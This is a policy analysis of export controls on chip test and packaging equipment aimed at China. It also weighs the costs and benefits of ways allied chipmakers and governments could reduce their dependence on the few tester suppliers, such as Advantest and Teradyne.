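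The debate has centred on lithography. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) names ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, and FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, calls immersion lithography the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain. The bill could still cover testers through its rules on buyers.

### Controls on the tool and controls on the buyer

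A control on a tool stops sales of that machine to anyone in the country, while a control on a buyer stops a company or factory from getting a wide range of equipment, rare or not. The MATCH Act combines both kinds of control (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, 2026).

For restricted factories, the original bill's buyer control covered every item that falls under US export rules or that the United States could bring under them. This included foreign machines with any controlled US parts or with chips made using US technology. An Advantest memory tester would almost certainly meet that definition, so the bill threatened tester sales to CXMT even if officials left testers off the list of restricted tools.

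Buyer controls suit HBM because few Chinese companies make memory, and they test and stack it themselves. The controls suit accelerators less well because a separate company can test the processors. The original bill covered factories that make advanced chips and any facility "manufacturing at the direction of" certain Chinese companies, including Huawei. A regulator would have to decide whether a company that only tests Huawei's chips is manufacturing them, and would have to notice if that company moved testers from phone chips to Huawei accelerators.

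Chip designers could be easier to identify than test companies, since a tester needs interface boards and a test program made for the particular chip. A rule might forbid suppliers from helping with the boards or programs for a listed designer's accelerators. But Chinese engineers can write their own test programs, and domestic companies can make boards, so the rule would delay testing more than prevent it.

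Both kinds of control can exempt foreign-owned plants. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the MATCH Act, notes that the act would let chip factories under US or allied control continue doing business in China. This would protect companies such as Samsung and SK hynix, which have memory plants there, but a tester's presence in China would not in itself be a violation.

The bill defined servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories to maintain their machines, and that some experts think the most advanced tools could all stop working within a year without those staff. Testers would probably last longer. If 2 per cent of working testers developed a fault each month that only the maker could repair, the same hypothetical rate as in the earlier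 illustration, 78 per cent would still work after a year.

The effect of restrictions is uncertain even for lithography. Toolmakers' engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could take jobs with the chip factories, and unauthorised companies already sell parts for foreign machines. ChinaTalk considers parts a greater problem for China than labour. For test machines, the hardest parts to replace would probably be the makers' own circuit boards and specialised chips.

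The most defensible control on test and packaging equipment in late 2026 would be a narrow one on sales of bonders, memory testers and their parts to Chinese HBM makers. It would affect few buyers and support existing rules. A ban on selling SoC testers to anyone in China would affect most of Advantest's Chinese business to target a small number of machines.

### Whether controls preserve dependence or hasten its end

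CSET's work from 2021 and 2022 argues that the United States and its allies benefit when China has to import advanced chips, because they can refuse to supply chips for uses that threaten security or human rights. China can escape this dependence only if it gets the tools to make the chips itself. Khan notes that only 8 per cent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies went to equipment and materials, while 65 per cent went to chip factories, which would still need foreign machines.

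This pattern has since weakened. CSIS describes very rapid growth in research spending by Chinese equipment makers, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese etching and deposition tools are now close to what advanced chips require. Dependence on foreign testers has lasted longer, though existing controls mostly do not cover SoC testers. China's continued purchases therefore show that chokepoints can persist for years without a ban, but they are not direct evidence of what a ban would do.

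CSIS disputes opponents' claim that export controls push China to replace foreign technology, saying China had this aim long before. A 2015 roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme set targets for domestic equipment, including a 30 per cent share of equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025, while the modern US controls began in 2018 with the telecoms company ZTE. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any US controls on that equipment. CSIS concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than export controls do.

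China wanted to make its own equipment before the controls, but they may have strengthened that ambition. CSIS says they made Chinese companies and the government want domestic equipment more. The memory maker YMTC feared future controls, so in 2019, before any major US control applied to it, it put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology. A long public debate about restricting testers could similarly give Chinese factories a reason and time to prepare.

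Other CSIS researchers are more critical of the controls. The first report in their series (The Republic of Agora, 2024) argues that controls have accelerated Chinese efforts to replace US technology with products from China or other countries ("design-out") and to develop methods that no longer need the restricted technology ("design-around"). A later report in the series, also on The Republic of Agora, says that Chinese chipmakers have moved quickly towards domestic equipment.

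Their main example of design-around is advanced packaging, which the first report says China hopes to use to "leapfrog" US and allied chipmakers. A company that cannot print the smallest circuits can join several less advanced dies to get a faster processor. This gives supporters of controls another argument for restricting packaging tools, because past controls on lithography have made these tools more valuable to China. The example also suggests that a ban on bonders would lead China to spend more on developing them.

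A ban on foreign testers would help Chinese tester makers with one of their main problems, which is finding buyers willing to help refine their machines. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2021) says that Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find such buyers, and lists cooperation with chip factories among five things that could speed up their progress. A Chinese accelerator designer has little reason to spend a year on a domestic tester while it can buy a V93000, but under a ban it would have no better choice.

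The same CSET report instead recommends restricting components that Chinese toolmakers need. CSIS says that these companies can no longer legally obtain US components, though enforcement is hard. For testers, the obvious candidates are FPGAs and the fast chips that drive each connection. Restricting these would slow Chinese toolmakers without forcing Chinese factories to buy from them. It would work best if the factories could still buy foreign testers, which a ban on testers would prevent.

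### What controls cost the suppliers

The evidence so far is mixed on whether controls reduce suppliers' revenue. CSIS found that between 2016 and 2024 the Chinese revenue of leading US, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers, including Advantest, kept growing after each round of controls, and often grew faster than their revenue elsewhere. But Chinese factories were stockpiling machines because they expected more controls, and the rules still allowed sales of older equipment. A complete ban on a supplier's main product would cost the supplier much more.

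If Advantest lost all its Chinese sales, its sales forecast for the year to March 2027 would fall from 1,863 billion yen to about 1,509 billion, still a third more than the year before. Advantest could also sell many of the machines intended for China to customers elsewhere while those customers are waiting for testers. The loss would be more serious in a downturn. It would also last, because Advantest would miss the further demand that China's new chip factories are due to create around 2028 and 2029.

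A control limited to memory makers would cost much less. Memory testers account for about 15 per cent of Advantest's sales in China, or roughly 3 per cent of its sales worldwide, and not all of those testers go to HBM makers.

Controls by one country alone can also shift business to competitors or move production abroad. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022) warned that ordinary US controls usually do not stop American companies' foreign factories from shipping machines to China. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can stop this for a while, but it gives foreign toolmakers a reason to remove American technology from their products. CSET therefore recommended a new system of joint controls with Japan and a few other allies.

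If only the United States restricted SoC testers, Teradyne would lose sales to Advantest and China would lose little. Teradyne would gain sales if only Japan restricted them. Japanese export law also may not apply in the same way to Advantest testers built in Southeast Asia as to those built in Japan.

Pressuring allies also has drawbacks. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government opposes the MATCH Act's reach into other countries, according to a comment under ChinaTalk's article that links to the letters. ChinaTalk thinks the allies would tolerate it because they have been negotiating for years and have worse disputes with Washington. A control on bonders would require help from South Korea and Singapore, which have had less time to prepare.

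### How China could retaliate

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters in April 2026 that China opposed US efforts to "coerce" other countries into a technological blockade. In July, after legislators moved to put the three measures into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ChinaTalk suggests that China could retaliate less harshly against a law from Congress than against a decision by the president, because the president could say he had no choice. It also acknowledges that China might ignore the difference and restrict rare earths anyway.

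Raw materials are China's most obvious means of retaliation. Khan and colleagues put China's share of world production in 2019 at 95.7 per cent for low-grade gallium, 83.6 per cent for tungsten and 82 per cent for magnesium. Some probe cards have tungsten needles, and many of the precise motors in probers and handlers contain rare-earth magnets. A shortage of either could delay complete test cells even if the testers arrived on time. But toolmakers need only small quantities, so they can stockpile these materials more easily than a carmaker could.

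In October 2025, China announced that it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips or the equipment that makes and tests them. It suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, so toolmakers deciding how large a stock of rare earths to keep need to know whether the rule is in force.

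China could also stop buying from foreign suppliers, but this would damage its own factories wherever domestic machines are not good enough. It would lose less by excluding only foreign tools of the kinds that Chinese companies already make, such as testers for analogue chips and simple dicing saws. Retaliation for a control on HBM equipment might therefore hurt Teradyne, which sells testers for car and industrial chips. Beijing might also put pressure on Teradyne through its Chinese-owned partner ficonTEC.

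## Choosing measures to reduce dependence on few suppliers

Chipmakers in allied countries depend on the same toolmakers whose machines governments may withhold from China. These chipmakers can prepare for a supply failure by placing orders further ahead, approving a second supplier or keeping stocks. Governments can pay for test facilities and new suppliers, block mergers and watch for shortages of parts.

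No measure protects against every kind of failure. A second Advantest factory, for example, would help after an earthquake but not in a dispute with Advantest. The times in this table are rough judgements, except for the time to approve a second supplier, which is Teradyne's estimate.

| Measure | What it helps with | Time before it helps | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer purchase commitments | Too little capacity when demand jumps | Six months to two years | Chip designers, OSATs |
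| Spare testers | A halt in deliveries, or a longer test | The delivery time of a tester | OSATs, chip designers |
| Second approved supplier | A halt, dispute or price rise at one supplier | 9 to 12 months for a first chip | Chip designers |
| Stocks of parts | Loss of service or spare parts | Weeks to months | OSATs, toolmakers |
| Shared test facilities | Too few engineers; small companies without testers | One to three years | Governments, industry groups |
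| Subsidy for a new supplier | Long-term dependence on two companies | Five years or more | Governments |
| Subsidy for a factory elsewhere | A disaster in one region | Two to four years | Governments |
| Merger review | Loss of the remaining competitors | At once | Governments, merging companies |
| Monitoring of parts suppliers | Shortages that hit several toolmakers | About a year | Governments, toolmakers |

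Few analyses from 2025 and 2026 deal directly with dependence on tester makers. In KPMG's *2026全球半導體產業大調查* (2026), a survey of the chip industry, 45 per cent of respondents cited speed and agility, which includes diversifying where they buy and build. This ranked above developing talent for the first time in three years. The result suggests wide interest in second sources but is not specific to testers. Estimates of the costs and benefits for testers therefore have to rely mostly on calculations with stated assumptions.

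### Purchase commitments

Under a purchase commitment, a chip designer or OSAT promises to buy a minimum number of testers over two or three years. The tester maker can then expand and order parts with long lead times at less risk of having unsold machines. The commitment moves part of that risk to the customer, unlike the unpaid 18-month forecasts that Advantest already receives.

Suppose an OSAT commits to 400 testers at $3 million each and then needs only 300. The extra 100 cost it $300 million. If the contract lets it cancel them for a fee of 20 per cent of their price, it pays $60 million instead.

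Commitments are worth more when delivery is slow. By September 2026, delivery times for packaging and test equipment had stretched to 12 months, according to *先進封裝商機無限大 台廠10檔必收* (2026), an article on SETN. The article is mainly about Taiwanese suppliers, so it does not show that Advantest's or Teradyne's customers were waiting that long. A buyer facing a 12-month wait needs to commit for more than a year to influence what its supplier builds.

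A purchase commitment does not protect the buyer if the supplier's factory burns down, and it can keep out a second supplier. A chip designer that has promised Advantest 90 per cent of its orders for three years can give Teradyne at most 10 per cent in that time, however good Teradyne's machines are. A designer that is approving a second supplier should therefore leave part of its future orders uncommitted.

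### The cost of idle testers and the cost of a shortage

Factories could also keep spare testers for use when deliveries stop. In the fuller example of tester demand, 1,325 SoC testers handle 10 million accelerators a year. Suppose the factories buy another 100 at $3 million each and leave them idle. Each year, the machines lose 20 per cent of their purchase price in value, financing costs 10 per cent, and floor space, maintenance and interface boards cost another 10 per cent. The yearly cost is:

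100 × $3 million × 0.4 = $120 million

That is $12 for each accelerator.

Now suppose that a halt in deliveries leaves the factories 100 testers short for six months while packages keep arriving. Each tester handles about 7,547 accelerators a year, so the missing machines would have tested:

100 × 7,547 × 0.5 ≈ 377,000 accelerators

At $30,000 each, these are worth $11.3 billion, but the factories can still ship most of them later. The loss is the cost of the delay, which depends on how quickly accelerators lose value and whether buyers wait. If each accelerator ships six months late:

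| Assumed effect of the delay | Loss per accelerator | Total loss | Spares pay if such a shortage occurs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing cost only, 5% of the price | $1,500 | $0.57 billion | Once in 5 years |
| Newer chips reduce its value by 15% | $4,500 | $1.7 billion | Once in 14 years |
| The buyer cancels and the seller loses $15,000 of profit | $15,000 | $5.7 billion | Once in 47 years |

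There is little evidence on how often such shortages occur. *Building Resilient Supply Chains*, a background paper on semiconductors by Bean and Kuehn, cites a study according to which companies should expect a disruption of two months or more every five years. That figure covers supply chains in general, and a six-month halt at one tester maker is probably much rarer. If the yearly chance were 2 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, such a halt would happen once in 50 years on average, and the spare testers would not quite pay for themselves even in the last row.

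Spares are even harder to justify if something else, such as HBM supply, limits output. If testers would limit output in only half of all halts, halts have to be twice as frequent for the spares to be worth their cost.

Spare testers look more useful as a buffer for new chips that take longer to test than expected. If designers launch a new generation every year and one launch in ten leaves factories 100 testers short for six months, the spares pay for themselves in the second and third rows. Engineers can also use the spares to develop test programs or run longer tests on a sample of chips, which lowers the net cost of keeping them.

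An OSAT has little reason to buy these machines on its own, because it would pay the $120 million a year while chip designers and data centres would bear most of the loss from a shortage. Nvidia's advance payments to KYEC are one way to solve this, because the company that gains from the extra capacity helps to pay for it.

### The value of a second approved supplier

The same figures give a rough limit on what a second approved supplier is worth as insurance. Suppose it could replace half of the missing testers, and that the shortage would otherwise cost $1.7 billion. With a 2 per cent chance of a halt each year, the expected saving is:

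0.02 × 0.5 × $1.7 billion = $17 million a year

This saving is for all 10 million accelerators. A designer making a tenth as many would save $1.7 million a year, yet its engineers would have to prepare almost as many boards and programs for each chip as a large designer's. Designers do not publish these costs, but $1.7 million would not pay for many engineers.

A second supplier also helps a buyer negotiate. By the earlier estimate, a 25 per cent rise in tester prices adds $12 to $30 to the cost of an accelerator. If competition kept prices 5 per cent lower, the saving would be $2.40 to $6 per accelerator, or $24 million to $60 million a year for 10 million accelerators. Under these assumptions, the lower prices are worth more to the buyer than protection against a halt.

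The approval also has to be in place before the halt begins. DQIndia quotes Elena Barbarini of Yole Group as saying that qualifying chip equipment, mainly wafer-making tools, typically takes 6 to 18 months. Teradyne's estimate for testers is similar.

### Stocks of parts and the means to use them

Spare parts cost much less than spare testers and protect a factory that loses its supplier's service. Suppose a plant has 100 testers, and each month 2 per cent of them develop a fault that normally only the maker can repair. The plant should expect an average of 12 such faults in six months, but the number will vary. If the faults are independent and any spare module can repair any fault, 12 modules would be too few in about 40 per cent of cases, and 18 would be enough in about 96 per cent. In practice the plant needs a separate stock for each kind of module, so the total would be larger.

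Modules are of no use if the plant's technicians cannot install and calibrate them. When Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK hynix, SK hynix lost their expertise even though it still had the bonders. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for training, repair manuals and diagnostic software when it orders a machine, while the seller still wants the sale. A seller that does not want to hand over the manuals and software can deposit them with a third party, which releases them to the buyer if the seller stops providing service.

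Probe cards need a larger reserve because they wear out. The factory in the earlier example runs 40 test cells and loses five cards a month, so it needs 30 spares to last six months but has only ten. At an assumed $200,000 per card, the other 20 would cost $4 million, little more than one tester. The cards lose nearly all their value when the chip they test goes out of production.

Toolmakers can also keep stocks of parts. Barbarini expects them to reserve long-term capacity with their suppliers of parts such as optics, vacuum and power systems, sometimes by buying shares in those suppliers. For tester makers, the equivalent parts would be the FPGAs and driver chips whose shortage Wang reported in June 2026.

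The best time to build a stock of parts is when they are plentiful. If every toolmaker tries to double its reserves during a shortage, the orders make the shortage worse, and the companies with the least money go without.

### SEMI's proposals and shared test facilities

In August 2026, SEMI made the year's most direct call for public support for testing. It asked Taiwan's government for a dedicated policy for testing and measurement, with money for research and equipment upgrades. It also asked for university programmes to train more engineers, and for advanced test facilities that companies could share.

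SEMI supported these requests with a survey. Before the press conference, it sent questionnaires to chip designers, wafer manufacturers, test companies and makers of test and measuring equipment, according to SETN. Respondents compared Taiwan with the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe:

| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Taiwan is strong in close integration with foundries and OSATs | 96.4% |
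| Taiwan is strong in test efficiency and cost control | 71.4% |
| Taiwan is strong in customisation and flexible delivery | 67.9% |
| Engineers should plan for testing earlier in chip design | 50% |
| Government should help companies take part in international standards bodies | 42.3% |

SEMI's announcement does not give the number of responses, but the percentages are consistent with a small sample. The three figures for Taiwan's strengths match 27, 20 and 19 companies out of 28, and 42.3 per cent matches 11 out of 26. Larger samples, such as 56, would also fit. If only 28 companies answered, each company's answer shifts a result by 3.6 percentage points.

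SEMI's members would also receive much of the money. The speakers at the event included the heads of Chroma and KYEC. The survey is good evidence of what these companies want, but it includes no estimate of how much the measures would cost or how many more chips Taiwan could then test.

None of the three requests mentions dependence on Advantest and Teradyne. Money for equipment upgrades could increase that dependence if companies spent it on more Advantest V93000s. A government that wants more choice of suppliers could pay a larger share of the cost when a company adds a tester from a second maker.

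A shared facility would be too small to replace lost production. Five testers could handle about 38,000 accelerators a year, or 0.4 per cent of the 10 million in the example. The testers would be more useful to engineers, who could convert a test program for another maker's machine without taking a tester out of production. A new toolmaker could also use the facility to show customers that its machine gives the same results as an established one.

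If each tester costs $3 million and the rest of its test cell costs $2 million, five cells would cost $25 million, plus staff and maintenance. The choice of machines matters as much as the number, because a facility with only V93000s would train another group of engineers on the market leader's machine. Chip designers would also need assurance that competitors using the same facility could not learn about their unreleased chips.

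Training addresses the staff shortage that SEMI's respondents reported, but it is slow. In a comment to the US Commerce Department, Hunt and Zwetsloot of CSET (2021) wrote that investment in domestic education would take many years to produce results. They recommended combining it with immigration reform to meet the need for workers sooner.

### Whether a third tester maker could survive

Suppose a new tester maker spends $300 million a year on development, wins 10 per cent of SoC tester sales and keeps half of its revenue after production costs. Its result depends on the size of the market:

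| Yearly SoC tester sales, all makers | Entrant's revenue | Left after production costs | Left after development |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.1 billion (2024) | $410 million | $205 million | Loss of $95 million |
| $6.9 billion (2025) | $690 million | $345 million | $45 million |
| $12 billion (rate of July to September 2026) | $1.2 billion | $600 million | $300 million |

The last market size is a rough yearly rate based on the two leaders' sales. The calculation leaves out the entrant's selling costs and the years before it has any customers. Even so, it suggests that market size was a stronger argument against a third supplier in 2024 than in late 2026. That argument would become strong again if sales fell back, and an entrant that started now might not be ready until after the boom.

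High profits give companies a reason to enter the market without a subsidy. 日本時事新聞 reports that Advantest expects an operating profit of 967 billion yen, or about $6.4 billion, in the year to March 2027. In Taiwan, where Chen attributes about two-thirds of listed equipment suppliers' growth to testing AI chips, a general subsidy might pay companies for work they would have done anyway. But Advantest's profits also let it spend far more on its next tester than an entrant could.

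Other late-stage tools have smaller markets. Worldwide sales of packaging and assembly equipment reached a record $6 billion in 2025, and SEMI expected them to grow by 9.2 per cent in 2026. If the $6 billion were split equally among ten kinds of machine, an entrant with a tenth of the market for one kind would have annual sales of $60 million. It would need a machine that cost much less to develop, or a subsidy that lasted for years.

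The government could pay part of a chip designer's cost of approving a new tester, because a development subsidy does not bring an entrant its first customer. The same payment could support a company that already makes simpler testers. Khan lists Taiwan and Italy, along with the United States and Japan, among the countries whose cooperation would matter for controls on logic testers. Taiwan's Chroma and Italy's SPEA make testers, but neither is a proven alternative to the V93000 for accelerators.

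Adding suppliers does not guarantee more capacity. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents US chip companies, reported that North American makers of the liquid chemicals used in chip factories earned low profits. Some had left the business and the others would not commit to expanding, so shortages recurred almost every year. If a subsidised price war left all tester makers with thin margins, they too might stop building capacity ahead of demand.

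A government can instead pay an existing supplier to build a plant in another country, but this protects only against local disasters. Running costs would rise modestly. Production costs were 35.7 per cent of Advantest's sales in the year to March 2026. If Advantest moved half of its output to a place where production cost 10 per cent more, its costs would rise by about 1.8 per cent of sales, excluding the cost of building the plant. If Advantest passed this increase on in full, an accelerator would cost $1 to $2 more.

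### Where public money has gone

Governments have put far more money into chip factories and packaging plants than into companies that make test equipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Week In Review* reported that the original US plan for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production, allotted $28 billion to leading-edge logic and memory chips, $10 billion to current-generation chips and $11 billion to research. The plan had no separate amount for test equipment.

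Some of the US money has gone to packaging. NIST, the agency that houses the CHIPS programme, proposed up to $400 million towards a $2 billion Amkor plant in Arizona and later announced the final award. The $1.575 billion for GlobalFoundries also covers an expansion for advanced packaging, according to NIST. Such plants move some testing to the United States, but they also add to demand for testers and bonders from the same suppliers.

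Equipment makers have received much less. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, updated in August 2026, lists up to $18 million for Edwards Vacuum to make pumps for chip factories, less than 0.05 per cent of the $39 billion that Congress provided for grants. It describes no award to a tester maker. At the time of the first award, SEMI's head for the Americas had called for "equipment, materials and advanced packaging" to benefit as well (I-Connect007's *SEMI Applauds Advancement of U.S. CHIPS and Science Act Incentives*).

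Research funding comes closer to supporting late-stage tools. An award to Applied Materials covers packaging equipment and processes, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *$1.4 billion awarded for domestic semiconductor packaging research, development* (2025). In the same round, the U.S. Department of Commerce awarded $1.1 billion to the non-profit organisation Natcast to run a shared packaging facility in Arizona. In August 2025, under a new administration, the department said it would take back Natcast's funding. Companies that plan to use a shared facility can therefore end up depending on a single public budget.

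Site Selection's *ADVANCED MATERIALS* reports that equipment makers can also benefit from the US investment tax credit, which was originally 25 per cent. Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025, but a company has to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. A tester maker that has not yet chosen a US site therefore has little time left to start building.

Programmes elsewhere show a similar pattern:

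| Place | Examples of support for packaging or test | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Up to 20 billion yen for a packaging research centre (2023); about 54 billion yen for packaging work at the chipmaker Rapidus (2024) | Samsung, Rapidus |
| South Korea | About 274 billion won for packaging research from 2025 to 2031 | Companies and research institutes |
| Taiwan | Tax credits for research and advanced production equipment | Chip companies with large research budgets |
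| European Union | Italian aid of 1.3 billion euros for a packaging and test plant (approved in 2024); a 730 million euro packaging pilot line | Silicon Box, research institutes |

Some of this research may help toolmakers indirectly, and a small grant to a tester maker could easily go unnoticed because governments rarely break down their spending by type of machine. But the large published awards go to companies that use late-stage equipment, and none of the examples funds a new source of testers.

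### Merger review

Competition authorities can keep the number of suppliers from shrinking further. When two sellers with shares a and b merge, the concentration index rises by 2ab. US guidelines presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. With Advantest at 66 per cent of SoC tester sales, buying a competitor with just 1 per cent would add:

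2 × 66 × 1 = 132 points

Almost any purchase of another SoC tester maker by Advantest would therefore meet the test. Blocking a deal costs the government far less than a subsidy, but it cannot bring back companies that earlier mergers absorbed. It may also prevent a struggling maker from finding a buyer that would keep its machines in production.

The index does not capture deals between companies in neighbouring markets. Semiconductor Digest reports that Advantest agreed to buy shares in the probe-card maker FormFactor as part of a technology partnership. FormFactor had bought Advantest's probe-card assets in 2020. Teradyne bought about 10 per cent of Technoprobe, another leading probe-card maker, in 2024. These partnerships may produce better test cells, but they could also harm customers if a probe-card maker gave its partner's testers earlier support or better terms. There is no public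 evidence that FormFactor or Technoprobe has done so.

An authority can allow such a deal on conditions. For Teradyne's purchase of TestInsight, for instance, a suitable condition would have been to keep supporting competitors' testers for a fixed number of years. Someone must check compliance long after the deal closes, and customers are usually the first to notice a breach.

### Monitoring suppliers of parts

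A tester maker may know its direct suppliers well but not the companies that supply them. A government can ask several toolmakers about the same parts and discover that they all depend on one factory. For each important part, it needs to know who supplies it, where it is made, how much stock the toolmaker holds and how long it would take to find a replacement. If a toolmaker has 12 weeks' stock of an FPGA and needs 40 weeks to redesign its circuit board for another one, a halt in supply would stop its production for up to 28 weeks.

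Governments have collected such information before. In 2021 the US Commerce Department made an emergency request for data on risks in the chip supply chain, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* describes. TSMC responded but withheld details about individual customers. Companies fear that such data could reach competitors or weaken them in negotiations, so a government may get better answers if it asks only about parts and promises to publish only totals.

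Taiwan started a similar effort for chip materials in August 2026. A senior economics ministry official said the government would help an industry alliance list key materials, find supply gaps and set up early warnings, according to *SEMI半導體材料聯盟成立* (蘇, 2026). It would also assess alternative sources and safety stocks. The plan does not cover testers, but the same steps would work for their parts.

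Bean and Kuehn describe international efforts to monitor supply chains. The United States, India, Japan and Australia have set up early-warning systems, and a supply-chain agreement among Indo-Pacific countries provides for crisis simulations and a network to coordinate responses. Monitoring costs little, but it only helps a government learn of a shortage earlier. The government can't relieve the shortage if nobody holds a stock or has approved an alternative part.

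### National self-sufficiency and dependence on allies

The best-known argument against duplicating suppliers comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association. In 2021 it estimated that fully self-sufficient supply chains in every region would need at least $1 trillion in extra investment and would raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. Its members account for 98 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue. They benefit from open trade and from the subsidies for US chip factories that the association recommended in the same document.

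The estimate is a reasonable argument against copying the whole industry in each region, but it does not apply to adding a second source for one tool. A 35 per cent price rise would add $10,500 to a $30,000 accelerator. Even if a second source made testers 25 per cent more expensive, the accelerator's price would rise by $12 to $30.

The association recommended targeted incentives and closer work with allies to address concentration. It had counted more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region had at least 65 per cent of the market, and 38 of them were types of equipment.

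In 2021, CSET researcher Khan thought self-sufficiency would be extremely difficult and costly for any country, and he wanted key parts of the supply chain to stay in the United States and allied democracies. He recommended public research funding for fields where these countries already lead, including chipmaking equipment and advanced packaging, and suggested a tax credit for making controlled tools.

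Hunt and Zwetsloot based their recommendations on market shares by country. Their list of concentrated technologies includes dicing tools, for which Japan has 85 per cent of the market and the United States has 2 per cent. It omits testers, whose market is split between the two countries. Yet their main proposal was to fund US chip factories, especially for the most advanced logic chips. These factories would reduce dependence on Taiwan for wafers, but the packaging plants that served them would still buy dicing tools from Japan.

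Khan sees supplier concentration among allies as partly an advantage, because a chokepoint is more robust when few suppliers make the product. A subsidised maker of test equipment in a country that refused to join export controls would weaken the chokepoint.

Allied governments sometimes restrict supplies to one another. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, which disrupted their operations and led them to develop more sources at home. Bean and Kuehn note that Japan did not fully restore South Korea's preferred status until 2023. Buying from a friendly country also does not protect a buyer from commercial disputes, such as the one between Hanmi and SK hynix, which are both South Korean.

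The Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, regards concentration itself as the problem. In a 2021 comment to the Commerce Department, it said monopolisation in the computing and communications industry was causing political and economic harm, and called for government action (*Open Markets Files Comment Letter with Department of Commerce*). Recent evidence from the tester market only partly supports this view, because Advantest's production capacity has risen steeply along with its margins.

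A government that accepts concentration among allies can still make it safer at little cost. Japan and the United States could agree not to restrict exports of testers and spare parts to each other's chipmakers, and decide in advance which users to supply first in a shortage. The agreement would not replace a destroyed factory, but it would make both governments less likely to respond to a shortage by keeping their own companies' testers at home.
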